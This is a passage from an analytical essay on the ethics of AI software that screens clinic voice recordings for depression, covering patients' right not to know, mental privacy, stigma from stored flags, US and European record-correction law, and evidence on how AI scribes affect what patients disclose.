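The most important difference between a doctor and the software is whether patients can tell they are being observed. The new mother could see her doctor watching, so she put on a cheerful face. People do this constantly, and a considerate friend who sees through it may decide to say nothing. If nobody had told her about the software, she could not choose how she appeared to it. An observant doctor can also decide not to mention what they notice, but this is harder after the software has flagged it if the doctor fears blame for ignoring the flag.

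A clinic can give patients a choice about what their voices reveal only by telling them about the analysis. They still can't control the jitter in their voices, but they can decline the analysis or talk at another time. Comparing the software to an observant doctor is a fair defense if patients know about it, but a poor one if the software works only because they don't know.

### The right not to know

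Some people would rather not learn that they are ill or likely to become ill. The right not to know is the claimed right to decline information about one's own health. Much of the debate concerns genetic tests that can reveal incurable conditions, such as Huntington's disease, decades before symptoms appear.

The Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine recognizes a right not to know. Article 10, quoted in *The best interests of the child and the return of results*, entitles people to know any information collected about their health, but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed." Countries may make exceptions to protect other people or in the patient's interest, for example when knowing would allow effective prevention. The convention does not bind the United States.

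Roberto Andorno, a legal scholar, bases the right not to know on autonomy. *The Right to Know* summarizes the argument that unwanted disclosure takes a decision about information away from the person it concerns and gives it to somebody else. In a 2004 article, Andorno added that people must say they do not want to know for the right to apply, because nobody can guess their wishes.

The knee patient has never heard of the analysis, so they cannot ask not to know its result. *A Qualitative Exploration of Ethical Aspects of Using AI in Parkinson Disease* reports a similar point from a debate about Parkinson's risk: people must understand that there is a risk to know about before they can consent to not knowing. So even if patients have to speak up to claim the right not to know, the clinic must first tell them about the software.

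John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argued in 2001 that it makes no sense to defend a choice to remain ignorant on grounds of autonomy. They reasoned that people govern their own lives by making decisions and decide worse without relevant facts, so someone who chooses ignorance gives up some autonomy. A depressed person who does not know why they are exhausted, for example, might quit a job or leave a marriage for the wrong reasons.

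In *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, Bortolotti (2012) replies that people who decline genetic information can still shape their own lives, which is a key part of autonomous decision-making. A person can reasonably decide which facts to build a life around. This reply is more convincing for a gene that may cause illness in 30 years than for depression, which affects decisions now and often responds to treatment. If a flag reliably revealed depression, Harris and Keywood would have the stronger argument.

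A patient learns little from a depression flag that is usually wrong. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* makes this point about uncertain medical findings in general. Critics say the right not to know has lost its purpose now that medicine can act on so many results, but their argument assumes that doctors can act on the result in question. A person who declines depression scoring may simply be avoiding a worry that would probably prove groundless.

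The best evidence on whether patients would want to know their risk of depression comes from Spain. For *Patients’ Opinions about Knowing Their Risk for Depression and What to Do*, Bellón, Moreno-Peral and colleagues (2014) held focus groups with 52 primary care patients in seven cities. They asked whether the patients would want to hear their result from predictD, a tool the team had developed to estimate a person's risk of major depression over the next year. Most welcomed the idea because they could then take precautions. They generally preferred to hear the result from their family doctor, whereas most of the American patients interviewed about suicide-risk software had preferred a therapist they knew.

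A few felt otherwise. One said, "Not to me!" Another would want the information only if something could be done about it. A third wanted the doctor to bring up depression in general terms, because a direct statement of risk could feel like an attack. Bellón and colleagues advise doctors to find out whether a patient wants the information before offering it, and to respect the answer.

The groups discussed an imaginary future service, and the researchers acknowledge hoping for favorable answers. They also excluded people whose doctors thought they had major depression at the time, the people a depression flag is meant to find. A warning about next year also gives a person time to prepare, while a flag suggests that something is already wrong. The interviews give good reason to expect that many patients would accept an offer of screening, but they don't justify skipping the offer, because a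 doctor cannot tell without asking which patient would say "Not to me!"

*A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis* cites a survey with an even more favorable result, in which all the patients wanted some information about their risk of psychosis at some point and 57% wanted it as early as possible. These patients were attending specialist mental health clinics, so they had already shown that they wanted help.

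### Mental privacy

The right not to know protects a patient from hearing a result. A clinic could respect it by showing the score to the doctor but not to the patient. That would have done little for the new mother, because she was hiding her depression from the doctor, and any complaint she had would be about being found out.

In 2017, Ienca and Andorno proposed a right to mental privacy as one of four new human rights in response to devices that record brain activity. One reason to protect these recordings is that people can't consciously control what their brain signals reveal, so they can't keep a thought private just by not saying it.

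Extending the right to voices is controversial because anyone in the room can hear a voice, whereas brain activity is private. The software also makes only a rough guess about a person's condition, as other people do all the time, rather than reading thoughts. A right against every such guess would forbid many ordinary acts of kindness that depend on guessing how someone feels.

The extension is more reasonable if it covers only some inferences. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that police had searched a house when they pointed a thermal imager at it from the street, even though the heat was escaping into the open air, because they had learned about the inside of a home using a device that the public did not generally have. Voice software similarly uses sounds that anyone can hear to draw conclusions that people in the room may be unable to reach. By this standard,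 the privacy claim is strongest for jitter and shimmer, which listeners barely notice, and weaker for words.

*Data mining for health* (Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues, 2018) found that existing ethical and legal rules for mental health care do not clearly apply to software that infers mood from phones and wearables. Patients can also give up their privacy by agreeing to the analysis, so the privacy argument counts only against secret detection. Defenders of passive screening can fairly say that doctors already know many private things about their patients, but doctors mostly know these things because the patient told them, agreed to a test or undressed for an examination.

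### When the score contradicts the patient

The new mother said she was well, the software scored her as severely depressed, and the doctor acted on the score. One way this can go wrong is testimonial injustice, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker defines in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) as giving someone's word too little credibility because of prejudice, for example when a doctor doubts a Black patient's report of pain. Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack shared concepts for making sense of their own experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women had trouble explaining, even to themselves, what was happening to them at work.

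Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd applied these ideas to medicine, arguing that clinicians too readily dismiss what sick people say as irrelevant or emotional. In *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, they and the psychiatrist Paul Crichton argue that people with mental disorders are even more likely to be dismissed because the stereotypes about them are so negative. As a medical student in Munich, Crichton saw a psychiatrist treat a young inpatient's claim to be related to the leader of the Soviet Union as a delusion, although it was true.

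Slack and Barclay (2023), in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, consider what happens when software infers a mental illness and the person denies it. Clinicians may treat the denial as a further symptom, and then nothing the patient says can count against the result. The risk grows when developers call such data "objective", because the patient's own account then looks merely subjective. O'Connell uses this language at the end of the article, describing a future in which care depends partly on what patients' voices "can objectively reveal".

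One objection is that doubting a patient is not always unjust. People hide depression, and a doctor who believed every "I'm fine" would miss many of them. *Antipsychotic Discontinuation through the Lens of Epistemic Injustice* accepts that some patients are sometimes unreliable, and counts doubting them as an injustice only when the doubt comes from an unjustified preconception. A doctor who weighs a screening score against what a patient says may just be assessing the evidence.

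A doctor should weigh a flagged patient's denial against the flag, because the denial can cancel it out. In the earlier example, the software flagged 367 new mothers, of whom 97 are depressed. Suppose the doctor asks them all about their mood and 38% of the depressed mothers deny being depressed, which is the share of depressed people in the all-ages survey who had ever hidden it from a clinician. If the 270 others truthfully say they are fine, the doctor hears "I'm fine" from 37 mothers who are depressed and 270 who are not. A flagged mother who denies being depressed then has about a 12% chance of being depressed, slightly less than the 13% chance she had before the software analyzed her voice. This calculation assumes that the software is equally accurate for mothers who hide their depression and those who admit it, which nobody has shown.

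A doctor who keeps pressing such mothers would therefore be wrong about seven out of eight of them. Even if the doctor isn't prejudiced, trusting a score too much has the same effect as prejudice, because a mother who is telling the truth finds that her doctor doesn't believe her.

Supporters of passive screening can reasonably reply to all these arguments that a flag only prompts a question. Nobody treats the patient because of a score, and the patient can still say no. Slack and Barclay would accept software used this way. They hold that a result should "at most trigger a conversation" and never justify involuntary treatment by itself. They also think such data could help patients, for instance by backing up someone who says a drug isn't working.

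The reply works if the doctor is prepared to accept the patient's answer. In O'Connell's story, the woman did not admit to depression when the doctor asked, and the conversation continued until she did. Being asked can also have serious consequences for a mother who fears social services, whatever she answers. A clinic that relies on this reply also has to accept what patients say when their scores are low. Slack and Barclay cite a concern that an emergency department might turn away someone who asks for help in a mental health crisis because an algorithm has rated them as unlikely to need it.

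The doctor could instead have told the new mother about the flag and asked whether it matched how she had been feeling. A mother who is only short of sleep can then say so. One who is depressed and ashamed has a chance to talk about it, and one who does not want to talk can decline.

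## Stigma and the depression flag in the medical record

A flagged patient can convince the doctor that the software is wrong. But if the clinic has stored the flag, people who never heard that conversation may read the flag years later. Their views of people with depression will partly determine how they interpret it.

### Public, self- and structural stigma

Stigma is the devaluation of people because of a trait or condition. Public stigma comes from other people. *Dignity in mental health care*, following the psychologists Corrigan and Watson, divides public stigma into stereotypes (such as the belief that depressed people are weak), prejudice (accepting the stereotype and feeling fear or anger because of it) and discrimination (acting on it, for example by avoiding someone). Self-stigma occurs when people with the condition believe the stereotypes about themselves. Structural stigma is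 part of laws, policies and institutional rules, such as a requirement to disclose any past depression on a licensing form.

*Global pattern of experienced and anticipated discrimination* (Lasalvia, Zoppei and colleagues, 2013) reported on interviews with 1,082 people diagnosed with major depression in 35 countries. Of these, 79% said they had experienced discrimination in at least one area of life, 37% had stopped themselves from starting a close relationship, and 25% had stopped themselves from applying for work. Because these are people's own accounts, some may have seen discrimination where there was none, and others would not have known why an employer turned them down.

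Of the 316 people with depression who expected discrimination in finding or keeping a job, 47% had never experienced that kind of discrimination. Their fears could still be well founded, because some may have avoided discrimination by hiding their depression or by not applying for jobs.

Newer figures mostly combine depression with other conditions. *Measuring discrimination experienced by people with a mental illness* covers 1,195 people in six world regions who had schizophrenia, depression, bipolar disorder or an anxiety disorder. About half said people at work had shunned or avoided them, and 31% had high self-stigma. *Self-stigma among clients of outpatient psychiatric clinics* cites an estimate that a fifth of people in Europe with depression or bipolar disorder have self-stigma.

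Public stigma toward depression has declined in the United States. In *Trends in Public Stigma of Mental Illness in the US, 1996-2018*, Pescosolido, Halpern-Manners and colleagues (2021) read survey respondents a description of a person with symptoms of a disorder. Between 2006 and 2018, reluctance to work with the person with depression fell by 18.1%, and reluctance to have them marry into the family fell by 14.3%.

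In England, the trend in stigma depends on how surveys ask about it. Ronaldson and Henderson (2024), in *Investigating changes in mental illness stigma and discrimination*, found that people had become less willing since 2019 to live or work with someone with a mental illness. But they were more willing than in 2007 to mix with "Stephen", a fictional man described as having symptoms of depression, though the survey didn't name the condition. Ronaldson and Henderson (2026), in *One year later*, found that general attitudes had worsened again, while answers about Stephen had not changed significantly. They suggest that people apply stereotypes more readily to a group of strangers than to someone who seems familiar. If so, a depression flag in the medical record may expose a patient to prejudice that a conversation would not, because later readers see the label and may never have met the patient.

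We know less about what stigma does to people's lives. In *Mental health stigma and its consequences*, Kågström, Guerrero and colleagues (2025) reviewed 448 studies and found that stigma was associated with worse outcomes in every area, but that evidence of cause and effect was limited. Only 32 of the studies followed people over time, and their results were mixed. In one, people with depression who endorsed stigma sought less help over the next six months. Another found no link between stigma and whether people kept taking antidepressants. Studies of structural stigma were especially rare, although a stored flag could do the most damage through rules about records, insurance and licenses.

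### Where the flag goes

A flag can leave traces in several places, and deleting one trace does not delete the others.

| Place | Who can see it | Whether the clinic can remove a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on the doctor's screen | The doctor, and staff who can read the system's logs | The alert closes, but the log usually remains |
| Visit note | Later clinicians, the patient, and anyone with access to the patient's portal | Easily before the doctor signs the note; afterward, usually only by adding a correction |
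| Problem list (a summary of the patient's conditions) | Everyone who opens the chart, often including clinicians elsewhere | The doctor can take it off the current list, but copies remain |
| Billing code | Billing staff and the health insurer | The clinic can correct the claim, but the insurer may keep the original |
| Software vendor's logs | The vendor's staff, within the limits of its contract | Depends on the contract |

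A depression flag can get into the visit note by accident. If the doctor tells a patient who came in about a knee about the flag while the scribe is still recording, the scribe may write "positive depression screen" in the draft. The doctor then has to notice the phrase and delete it before signing.

A flag alone should not produce a billing code for depression. American coding rules bar outpatient clinics from coding a diagnosis that is only "probable" or "suspected". A separate code for depression screening records that screening took place, but not the result. However, a busy doctor may pick "depression, unspecified" to account for ten minutes spent talking about mood, which would leave the patient with a diagnosis on file and nothing in the code to show that it came from software.

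HIPAA lets clinicians share records for treatment without asking the patient, so a surgeon who takes over the knee problem can also receive the flag. The law gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a reprint of the rules by the law firm Bricker Graydon, defines as notes that a mental health professional makes about a counseling session and keeps separate from the rest of the record. The definition excludes clinical test results. A flag from a knee visit therefore gets the same protection as a blood pressure reading, unless state law adds more.

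Patients can't easily find out who has received the flag. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020) and the section that follows it, they can ask for a list of disclosures from the past six years. The list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and running the clinic, which is how a flag would normally reach a surgeon or a health insurer.

### The patient portal

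Patients may see the flag before anyone explains it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking", which includes unreasonably keeping patients from their own electronic records. The rule covers records that a clinic uses to make decisions about a patient, and a score that prompts a doctor to ask about depression seems to qualify. Many clinics release notes and results to the patient's online portal as soon as they are ready, so the knee patient could read "depression risk: high" on a phone while the doctor is with someone else.

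A clinic can't withhold the flag just to spare the patient distress. A clinic that blocks patients' access to their own records to prevent harm must reasonably believe that doing so will substantially reduce a risk to someone's life or physical safety, according to *FAQ Topics* from ONC, the federal health IT office. The same standard applies when the clinic suspects the information is wrong, according to ONC's *In which patient access cases does the Preventing Harm Exception recognize*. The rule stops clinics from hiding their mistakes, but it also makes it likely that some patients will learn of a false flag from a screen.

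Enforcement has been slow. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the government's complaint portal had received more than 2,500 submissions by July 2026, mostly from patients, but that the government had not publicly penalized any provider. In October 2026, the government loosened its certification rules for record software but put off decisions on information blocking (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). A final HIPAA rule announced the next month sets a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records (Pennic, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026).

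Other people may use the portal as well. A husband may have his wife's password, and an adult daughter may have her own login to manage her father's appointments. *Sharing Information Related to Mental Health*, guidance from the US health department, explains that parents usually count as a minor child's personal representatives, with the same right to the full record as the patient. State law can limit this, and a provider can refuse access to a representative who would endanger the patient, but only after recognizing the danger. When a teenager comes in with a sprained ankle and says nothing about mood, the doctor has no reason to think about what the parents will read that evening.

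### Correcting a false flag

American patients have a right to ask a clinic to correct a false depression flag, but not to have it deleted. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the clinic has 60 days to respond and can take another 30 if it explains the delay. If it agrees to the correction, it must at least attach it to the entry or link the two. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform anyone the patient names, and anyone it knows has the flagged information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient.

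The government's commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* confirms that clinics don't have to delete anything, though they may if other laws allow it. Many people who commented on the draft rule wanted corrections added without replacing the original entry, so that later clinicians could still see it. This makes sense for a mistaken diagnosis that led to treatment, because a later doctor may need to know why the patient took a drug. It makes less sense for a software score that led only to one question, to which the patient answered "I'm fine" and nothing more was done.

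A clinic can also refuse to amend a record that is "accurate and complete". Suppose the chart of a patient who was never depressed reads "voice analysis: signs of depression detected". The clinic could argue that the entry is accurate because the software did produce that result, while the patient could argue that it is incomplete without the doctor's finding. If the clinic refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the clinic must include, at least in summary, whenever it discloses the entry. A hospital that received the flag from the clinic can generally refuse to amend it because the hospital did not create the entry, so the patient has to go back to the clinic.

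The right to correction also covers records that a vendor keeps for the clinic, if the clinic uses them to make decisions about patients. The clinic's contract must require the vendor to make the corrections. Logs that the vendor keeps only to monitor its software probably aren't covered, so the original score could stay on the vendor's server even after a patient has the chart corrected.

European law gives patients a better argument for deletion. The GDPR lets organizations keep personal data only as long as the data's purpose requires. A flag's purpose is to prompt the doctor to ask about mood, so once the patient has answered and the doctor has ruled out depression, the clinic would need another reason to keep the flag. Patients can also demand that a clinic correct inaccurate data, but the right to erasure is weaker because it has an exception that can cover health care records. Britain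 kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its data regulator advises that a record should usually show both a mistaken diagnosis and the later finding.

From 2029, the European Health Data Space regulation, which the EU adopted in 2025, will let patients restrict which health professionals can see parts of their electronic record and find out who has looked at it. A patient could then hide a depression flag from a knee surgeon without having to prove it wrong.

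### Physical symptoms put down to depression

Diagnostic overshadowing occurs when a clinician attributes a physical symptom to a patient's psychiatric diagnosis and so delays or skips a physical examination. Some participants in the interview study *Although I'm mentally ill* described this, saying that clinicians treated their physical complaints differently after learning of a mental health diagnosis. Pain is a common example. The review *Nurses' Experiences of Pain Management for Patients With Diagnosed Mental Health Conditions* cites research in which patients with mental health conditions received fewer pain assessments than patients with medical conditions.

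The best measurements come from heart attack care, where short delays matter and hospitals record them. Ontario hospitals admitted 6,784 heart attack patients in the year from April 2004, of whom 680 had a history of depression in their chart. Emergency staff gave a low priority to 39.1% of these patients, compared with 32.7% of the others. After adjustment for other differences, patients with charted depression had 26% higher odds of a low priority, while a history of asthma or chronic lung disease made no statistically significant difference. Patients with charted depression also waited a median of 20 minutes for an electrocardiogram, compared with 17 for the others, and 53 minutes for clot-dissolving drugs, compared with 37.

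These figures do not prove that staff dismissed anyone's chest pain because of a depression diagnosis in the chart. Depressed people may describe a heart attack differently, and a triage nurse may not have read the history before setting a priority. But the comparison with lung disease makes it harder to blame the delay on chronic illness in general.

All this evidence concerns people with a diagnosis or a recorded history. No published study appears to have tested whether an unconfirmed software score has the same effect. A careful doctor would give a score less weight than a diagnosis, but a nurse reading quickly may not notice the difference, especially if the chart displays both as "depression".

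### Life and disability insurance

The Affordable Care Act generally bars American health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of past illness. Life and disability insurers usually may do both, and they often ask applicants to authorize the release of their medical records. HIPAA allows the release once the applicant has signed. A model state law quoted in the federal commentary on HIPAA lists applications for life and disability insurance as one reason patients need to be able to correct their records.

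Some of the insurance harms of a depression diagnosis are well documented. Many American group disability policies pay for only 24 months for a disability caused by mental illness, although they may pay until retirement for a physical one. In Australia, Ella Ingram bought travel insurance for a school trip, then developed depression and had to cancel. The insurer, QBE, rejected her claim because the policy excluded mental illness. In 2015 a tribunal in Victoria ruled that this was unlawful discrimination and awarded her compensation.

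For an unconfirmed score, the harm is still hypothetical but plausible. An insurer asks on its application form whether the knee patient has ever been diagnosed with or treated for depression, and the patient truthfully answers no. The insurer then finds "signs of depression detected" in the record and suspects the patient of hiding something. It might accept the doctor's explanation, ask for a psychiatric report or delay the decision. A disability insurer might later use the same entry to argue that a claim for knee pain is really a claim for depression, which is subject to the 24-month limit.

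### Pilots, doctors and soldiers

Most American employers have no right to see an employee's medical record. The Americans with Disabilities Act also protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as having an impairment, so it can cover a worker who loses a job over a mistaken depression flag, if the worker can prove the flag was the reason. People in occupations with their own medical rules have more to lose from an entry in their record.

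The US Federal Aviation Administration's medical form asks pilots about any history of depression and about visits to health professionals in the past three years. Pilots must list even a visit for a sore knee, and the agency can ask for the records. Since 2010 the agency has cleared some pilots who take certain antidepressants, but the evaluation can ground them for months. In a survey of 3,765 American pilots (Hoffman et al., 2022), 56% said they had avoided health care in some way for fear of losing their medical certificate. This figure does not measure how often pilots actually lose their certificates.

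Doctors have similar fears. Gold and colleagues (2016) surveyed 2,106 female American physicians, and nearly half believed they had at some time met the criteria for a mental illness without seeking treatment. Fear of having to report a diagnosis to a licensing board was among the main reasons. Many boards have since stopped asking about past diagnoses and ask only about conditions that currently impair a doctor's work. The clearest official finding of harm in professional licensing came in 2014, when the US Department of Justice concluded that Louisiana's system for admitting lawyers discriminated against applicants with mental health diagnoses, partly by imposing burdensome conditions on their licenses.

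A depression flag can complicate joining the American military. As of 2024, enlistment standards disqualified applicants who had had symptoms of a depressive disorder, or been treated for one, in the past 36 months, unless they got a waiver. Since 2022, the military's examining doctors have been able to search applicants' civilian records electronically, so an applicant might have to explain a flag they had forgotten or never knew about. Because the rule covers symptoms as well as diagnoses, a note that software detected "signs of depression" could raise a question that a normal PHQ-9 score would not.

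Mao and colleagues suggest using automated systems to screen for mental disorders in the military. A soldier has less privacy than the knee patient, because military clinicians can tell a commander about some mental health problems, such as those that pose a risk to the soldier or the mission. The gap between named and anonymous answers among returning troops, described earlier, suggests that many soldiers answer with this in mind. Software that didn't rely on their answers would find more of the soldiers who are ill, but those soldiers' careers would still be at risk.

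### Whether screening everyone reduces stigma

Supporters of passive screening can also cite stigma in its favor, because if software scores every visit, patients don't have to raise the subject first. Mao and colleagues list stigma among the main barriers to getting help that automated assessment could overcome. Rodrigo and Duñabeitia (2025), in *Listening to the Mind*, call passive voice monitoring "a compelling alternative" to relying on what patients report.

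Screening everyone singles nobody out, as with routine HIV testing, and a doctor who brings up depression can help a patient who is too ashamed to mention it. But a clinic can get much the same benefits openly by giving every patient the PHQ-2.

The flag singles people out. A doctor who knows that the software flags two patients in five may give a flag little weight, but an insurer or an emergency nurse who sees a single chart has no way of knowing how common flags are.

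The larger difficulty is that the software discloses for the patient. People with a stigmatized condition usually choose whom to tell and when. Someone might tell a sister this month, a doctor after a job interview, and an employer never. With a flag, the doctor finds out today, and if the clinic stores it, so does anyone who later opens the record. Lasalvia and colleagues found that people who preferred to conceal their depression had experienced more discrimination than those who were open about it, with average scores of 4.18 and 2.25 on the survey's scale. The people passive screening is best placed to expose may therefore be those who have been treated worst when others knew. This finding is a correlation, and some people who conceal their depression would be better off telling a doctor. But a clinic can let them do so in confidence without adding an entry to a widely shared record.

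Secrecy could also reinforce the stigma by suggesting that depression is too shameful to mention, whereas asking every patient about mood, as a clinic might ask about smoking, treats it as an ordinary health problem. Nobody appears to have measured whether either approach changes how patients feel about depression, so the claim that passive screening reduces stigma remains a hypothesis. It is most plausible when patients know about the screening and the result stays with their doctor.

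### One false flag, discarded or stored

Suppose the knee patient isn't depressed but the software scores the visit above the cut-off. The doctor mentions the flag and asks about mood. The patient says things are fine and scores 3 on the PHQ-9, well below the threshold for a positive screen.

In the first design, the score appears on the doctor's screen, and the program deletes it when the doctor closes the visit. The vendor deletes its copy too. The doctor removes the scribe's line about the flag from the draft and signs a note that reads, "Asked about mood. PHQ-9 score 3, no evidence of depression." Two years later the patient goes to an emergency department with chest pain, and the nurse who opens the chart finds a normal screening result, as a disability insurer would.

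In the second design, the program files the score with the patient's test results, where other people can see it without anyone breaking a privacy law. It appears in the portal that afternoon, and the patient's husband sees it while checking the date of the next appointment. The knee surgeon gets it with the referral. The patient asks for a correction, and up to 90 days later the clinic attaches a note to the score explaining that the doctor found no depression, and sends the note to the surgeon. In the emergency department, the nurse sees "signs of depression detected" in a list of results and has to open the entry to read the correction.

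Stored scores also accumulate. At the specificity that Chen and colleagues found for GPT-OSS, a patient who is not depressed has about a 33% chance of a false flag at each visit. If the errors at different visits were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in five visits would be

1 − 0.669⁵ ≈ 87%

The true figure is probably lower, because software that wrongly flags a patient because of how they speak will tend to do so every time. But those patients would collect repeated false flags, which a later reader of the record could mistake for confirmation.

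Discarding scores also has drawbacks. At a prevalence of 8%, 59 flags per 1,000 visits would be correct. If doctors followed up only 22% of them, the rate at which the Vanderbilt doctors documented an assessment after a pop-up, about 46 would be discarded without anyone asking the patient about depression. The clinic also could not check how often its flags were right, or whether they were wrong more often for some groups. If a flagged patient later attempted suicide, neither the family nor the clinic could establish what the doctor had seen.

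A clinic can avoid most of these problems by treating the flag as a task rather than a test result. The flag would stay in a work list outside the main chart until someone had asked the patient about it, or for a fixed period such as 30 days. The clinic would then delete it, keeping only anonymous counts of flags, interviews and confirmed cases by age, sex and language. Patients could still ask to see a flag while it existed, because the clinic would be using it to make decisions about them. The clinic would need to check the deletion schedule against its state's rules on keeping medical records. It would also need to adopt the schedule before scoring anyone, since deleting a score after something has gone wrong could look like destroying evidence. If the doctor diagnoses depression after the interview, the chart can include the diagnosis and the symptoms that support it, so the score isn't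 needed there.

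## How recording and analysis affect what patients tell their doctors

Deleting flags promptly protects patients, but it won't reassure anyone who hasn't heard about it. If the knee patient learns that the clinic searches recordings for signs of mental illness, they might leave out the canceled holiday, say they are sleeping well, or put off the appointment. The doctor would then learn less about both the patient's mood and the knee, because lost sleep and abandoned plans show how bad the pain is.

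If patients disclosed less, the software would also have less information to analyze. The models that Chen and colleagues tested depend on what people say, and their published error rates come from patients who had no reason to guard against being scored, so the models might do worse on patients who know about the analysis.

### What patients know about the software

A patient who knows only that the doctor is recording the visit to write the clinical note may worry about who will hear the audio. If so, they can avoid a subject or ask the doctor to pause the recording.

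If the doctor also says that software will check the recording for signs of depression, the patient may worry that anything else they say could count as a sign. Patients may not know what to avoid when a program counts how often they say "I" or measures jitter, the tiny variations in vocal pitch, so a cautious patient may talk less.

Unannounced analysis doesn't change what patients say at first, and part of its appeal is that the software gets unguarded speech. The effect comes when patients find out, perhaps from a news story, a doctor who mentions that the software flagged them, or their own medical notes, which is how Jose Saucedo says he learned of his recording. Someone who discovers a hidden depression score may wonder which earlier visits the clinic also scored, and may not believe the clinic when it says it has stopped. Other patients may hear about it too.

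*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that patients may misunderstand whether a scribe records, stores, analyzes or reuses their conversation. If some clinics secretly score visits for depression, patients at other clinics may start telling their doctors less, even when the scribe only writes notes.

### Surveys about recording for notes

Nearly all the research concerns recordings that patients know about and that doctors use only for notes. The most detailed figures come from *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, a study at NYU Langone Health in New York. Between March and December 2024, the researchers recruited 18 clinicians, whom they watched at work and interviewed. They also paid 103 patients $30 each to complete an hour-long survey through a research app. All the patients reported having had a visit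 with a scribe.

Of these patients, 77 (74.8%) were comfortable or very comfortable with their doctor using an AI scribe. After a brief description, 84 (81.6%) consented to its use, but only 57 (55.3%) did after being told about its AI features, data storage and the companies involved. At least 27 people, about a third of those who had agreed, therefore changed their minds. This suggests that Kaiser Permanente's refusal rate of under 0.5% may be so low partly because patients learn so little.

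Comfort also depended on the subject. At a routine physical, 63.1% said the scribe would not change how they behaved. But 35.0% said they would be likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illegal activity.

Among the patients, 63.1% were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, but only 30.1% were comfortable with it helping to make a diagnosis, which is closer to what a depression flag does.

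These are people's predictions about themselves, and nobody compared what they said with and without a recorder. The participants were also fairly young, with an average age of 37, and more than four in five had a college degree or postgraduate education. Still, modest self-censorship could cancel out much of what a depression program finds. In 1,000 visits at a prevalence of 8%, doctors who recognize half of all cases would find 40 of the 80 depressed patients unaided, and the software might add about 30 more. If 35% of the 40 hid their symptoms because they knew about the analysis, and their doctors missed them, the clinic would lose 14 cases, nearly half as many as the software added, though the software might still flag some of the 14. The true loss could be much smaller, since people who hold something back don't necessarily hide everything. But a clinic that counted only the cases its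 software found would not notice any loss.

Respondents to a larger survey were somewhat more favorable to scribes. Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, emailed 9,171 primary care patients at UC Davis Health in early 2024, before the health system introduced a scribe. Of the 1,893 who completed the survey, 48% expected a scribe to improve their visits, 33% were neutral and 19% expected it to make them worse. Among the 64 respondents aged 18 to 30, 31% expected it to make visits worse. Of all respondents, 87% were over 50, although people aged 50 and over make up less than half of the health system's patients.

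The invitation asked people to focus on note-taking and promised that a doctor would review the notes. Many respondents liked the idea because they disliked how doctors take notes now. In 23% of comments about current note-taking, patients complained that a doctor typing during the visit felt impersonal or distracted. If they accepted a recording, the doctor could look at them instead of the keyboard. A depression program does not add this benefit, because the scribe has already freed the doctor from typing.

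Surveys taken after visits can miss the effect of recording on what patients say. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, most patients found the scribe helpful and wanted their doctor to use it again. But most of them were 70 or older, and the researchers did not ask about privacy, trust or communication with the doctor.

### What happens when the recorder is on

Patients seem to expect more self-censorship than they report afterward. For *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch family doctors, about half before the doctors started using a scribe and half after. They also interviewed 48 patients. Most of the doctors and patients thought a scribe could make it harder to talk about subjects such as domestic violence, addiction or mental health, but when asked, most patients said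 they had not felt inhibited themselves. A questionnaire about barriers to communication also showed no difference between the two periods.

This is encouraging for scribes, but it is weak evidence of how people behave when they know they are being recorded, because most of the patients had not noticed the microphone or the software. Some of the doctors said they usually didn't explain the tool because it took too long. The notes written with the scribe also contained about 20% fewer symptoms. The patients may have mentioned fewer, or the software may have left some out.

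American medical records show the opposite pattern. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate the psychiatric symptoms described in 20,302 notes from annual checkups in Massachusetts. Notes from visits with an AI scribe scored higher for every type of symptom than notes by doctors working alone. If recording made patients say less about their symptoms, the effect was too small to show up in the notes. But the scribe's notes were also about 70% longer, so the higher scores may just reflect remarks that doctors would have left out.

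Doctors were less likely to act on depression at these same visits. They recorded a depression diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or made a mental health referral at 14% of visits with an AI scribe, compared with 17% of visits without one during the same period. Average PHQ-9 scores were the same in both groups. Castro and colleagues suggest that automating the notes may make doctors less likely to act, though the doctors who adopted scribes may also have differed from the rest. Either way, putting more of what patients say in the record doesn't necessarily benefit them.

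In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, 7 of 17 Toronto family doctors described patients reconsidering what to disclose because of the scribe, sometimes after agreeing to it. One man did not want a very sensitive issue recorded, even though the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought he didn't want "somebody else to formulate an opinion" about him. Depression software produces an assessment of that kind, so a promise to delete the audio would not have answered his objection.

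But a scribe can also make it easier to talk. Another of the Toronto doctors said patients with mental health problems felt more heard now that the doctor had stopped typing. A doctor quoted in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* valued better eye contact in conversations about domestic violence. A clinic that adds depression analysis to its scribe could lose some of this benefit.

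Doctors may also guard their own speech. One NYU specialist said that people who know they are being recorded are "going to be more careful" about what they say. *The recording of mental health consultations by patients* raises a similar concern that doctors may ask fewer probing questions when patients make and share recordings. This matters for depression software because patients disclose less when nobody asks, and because the clinicians' words were as informative as the patients' in the study by Chen and colleagues.

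### The Kaiser dispute over recorded therapy

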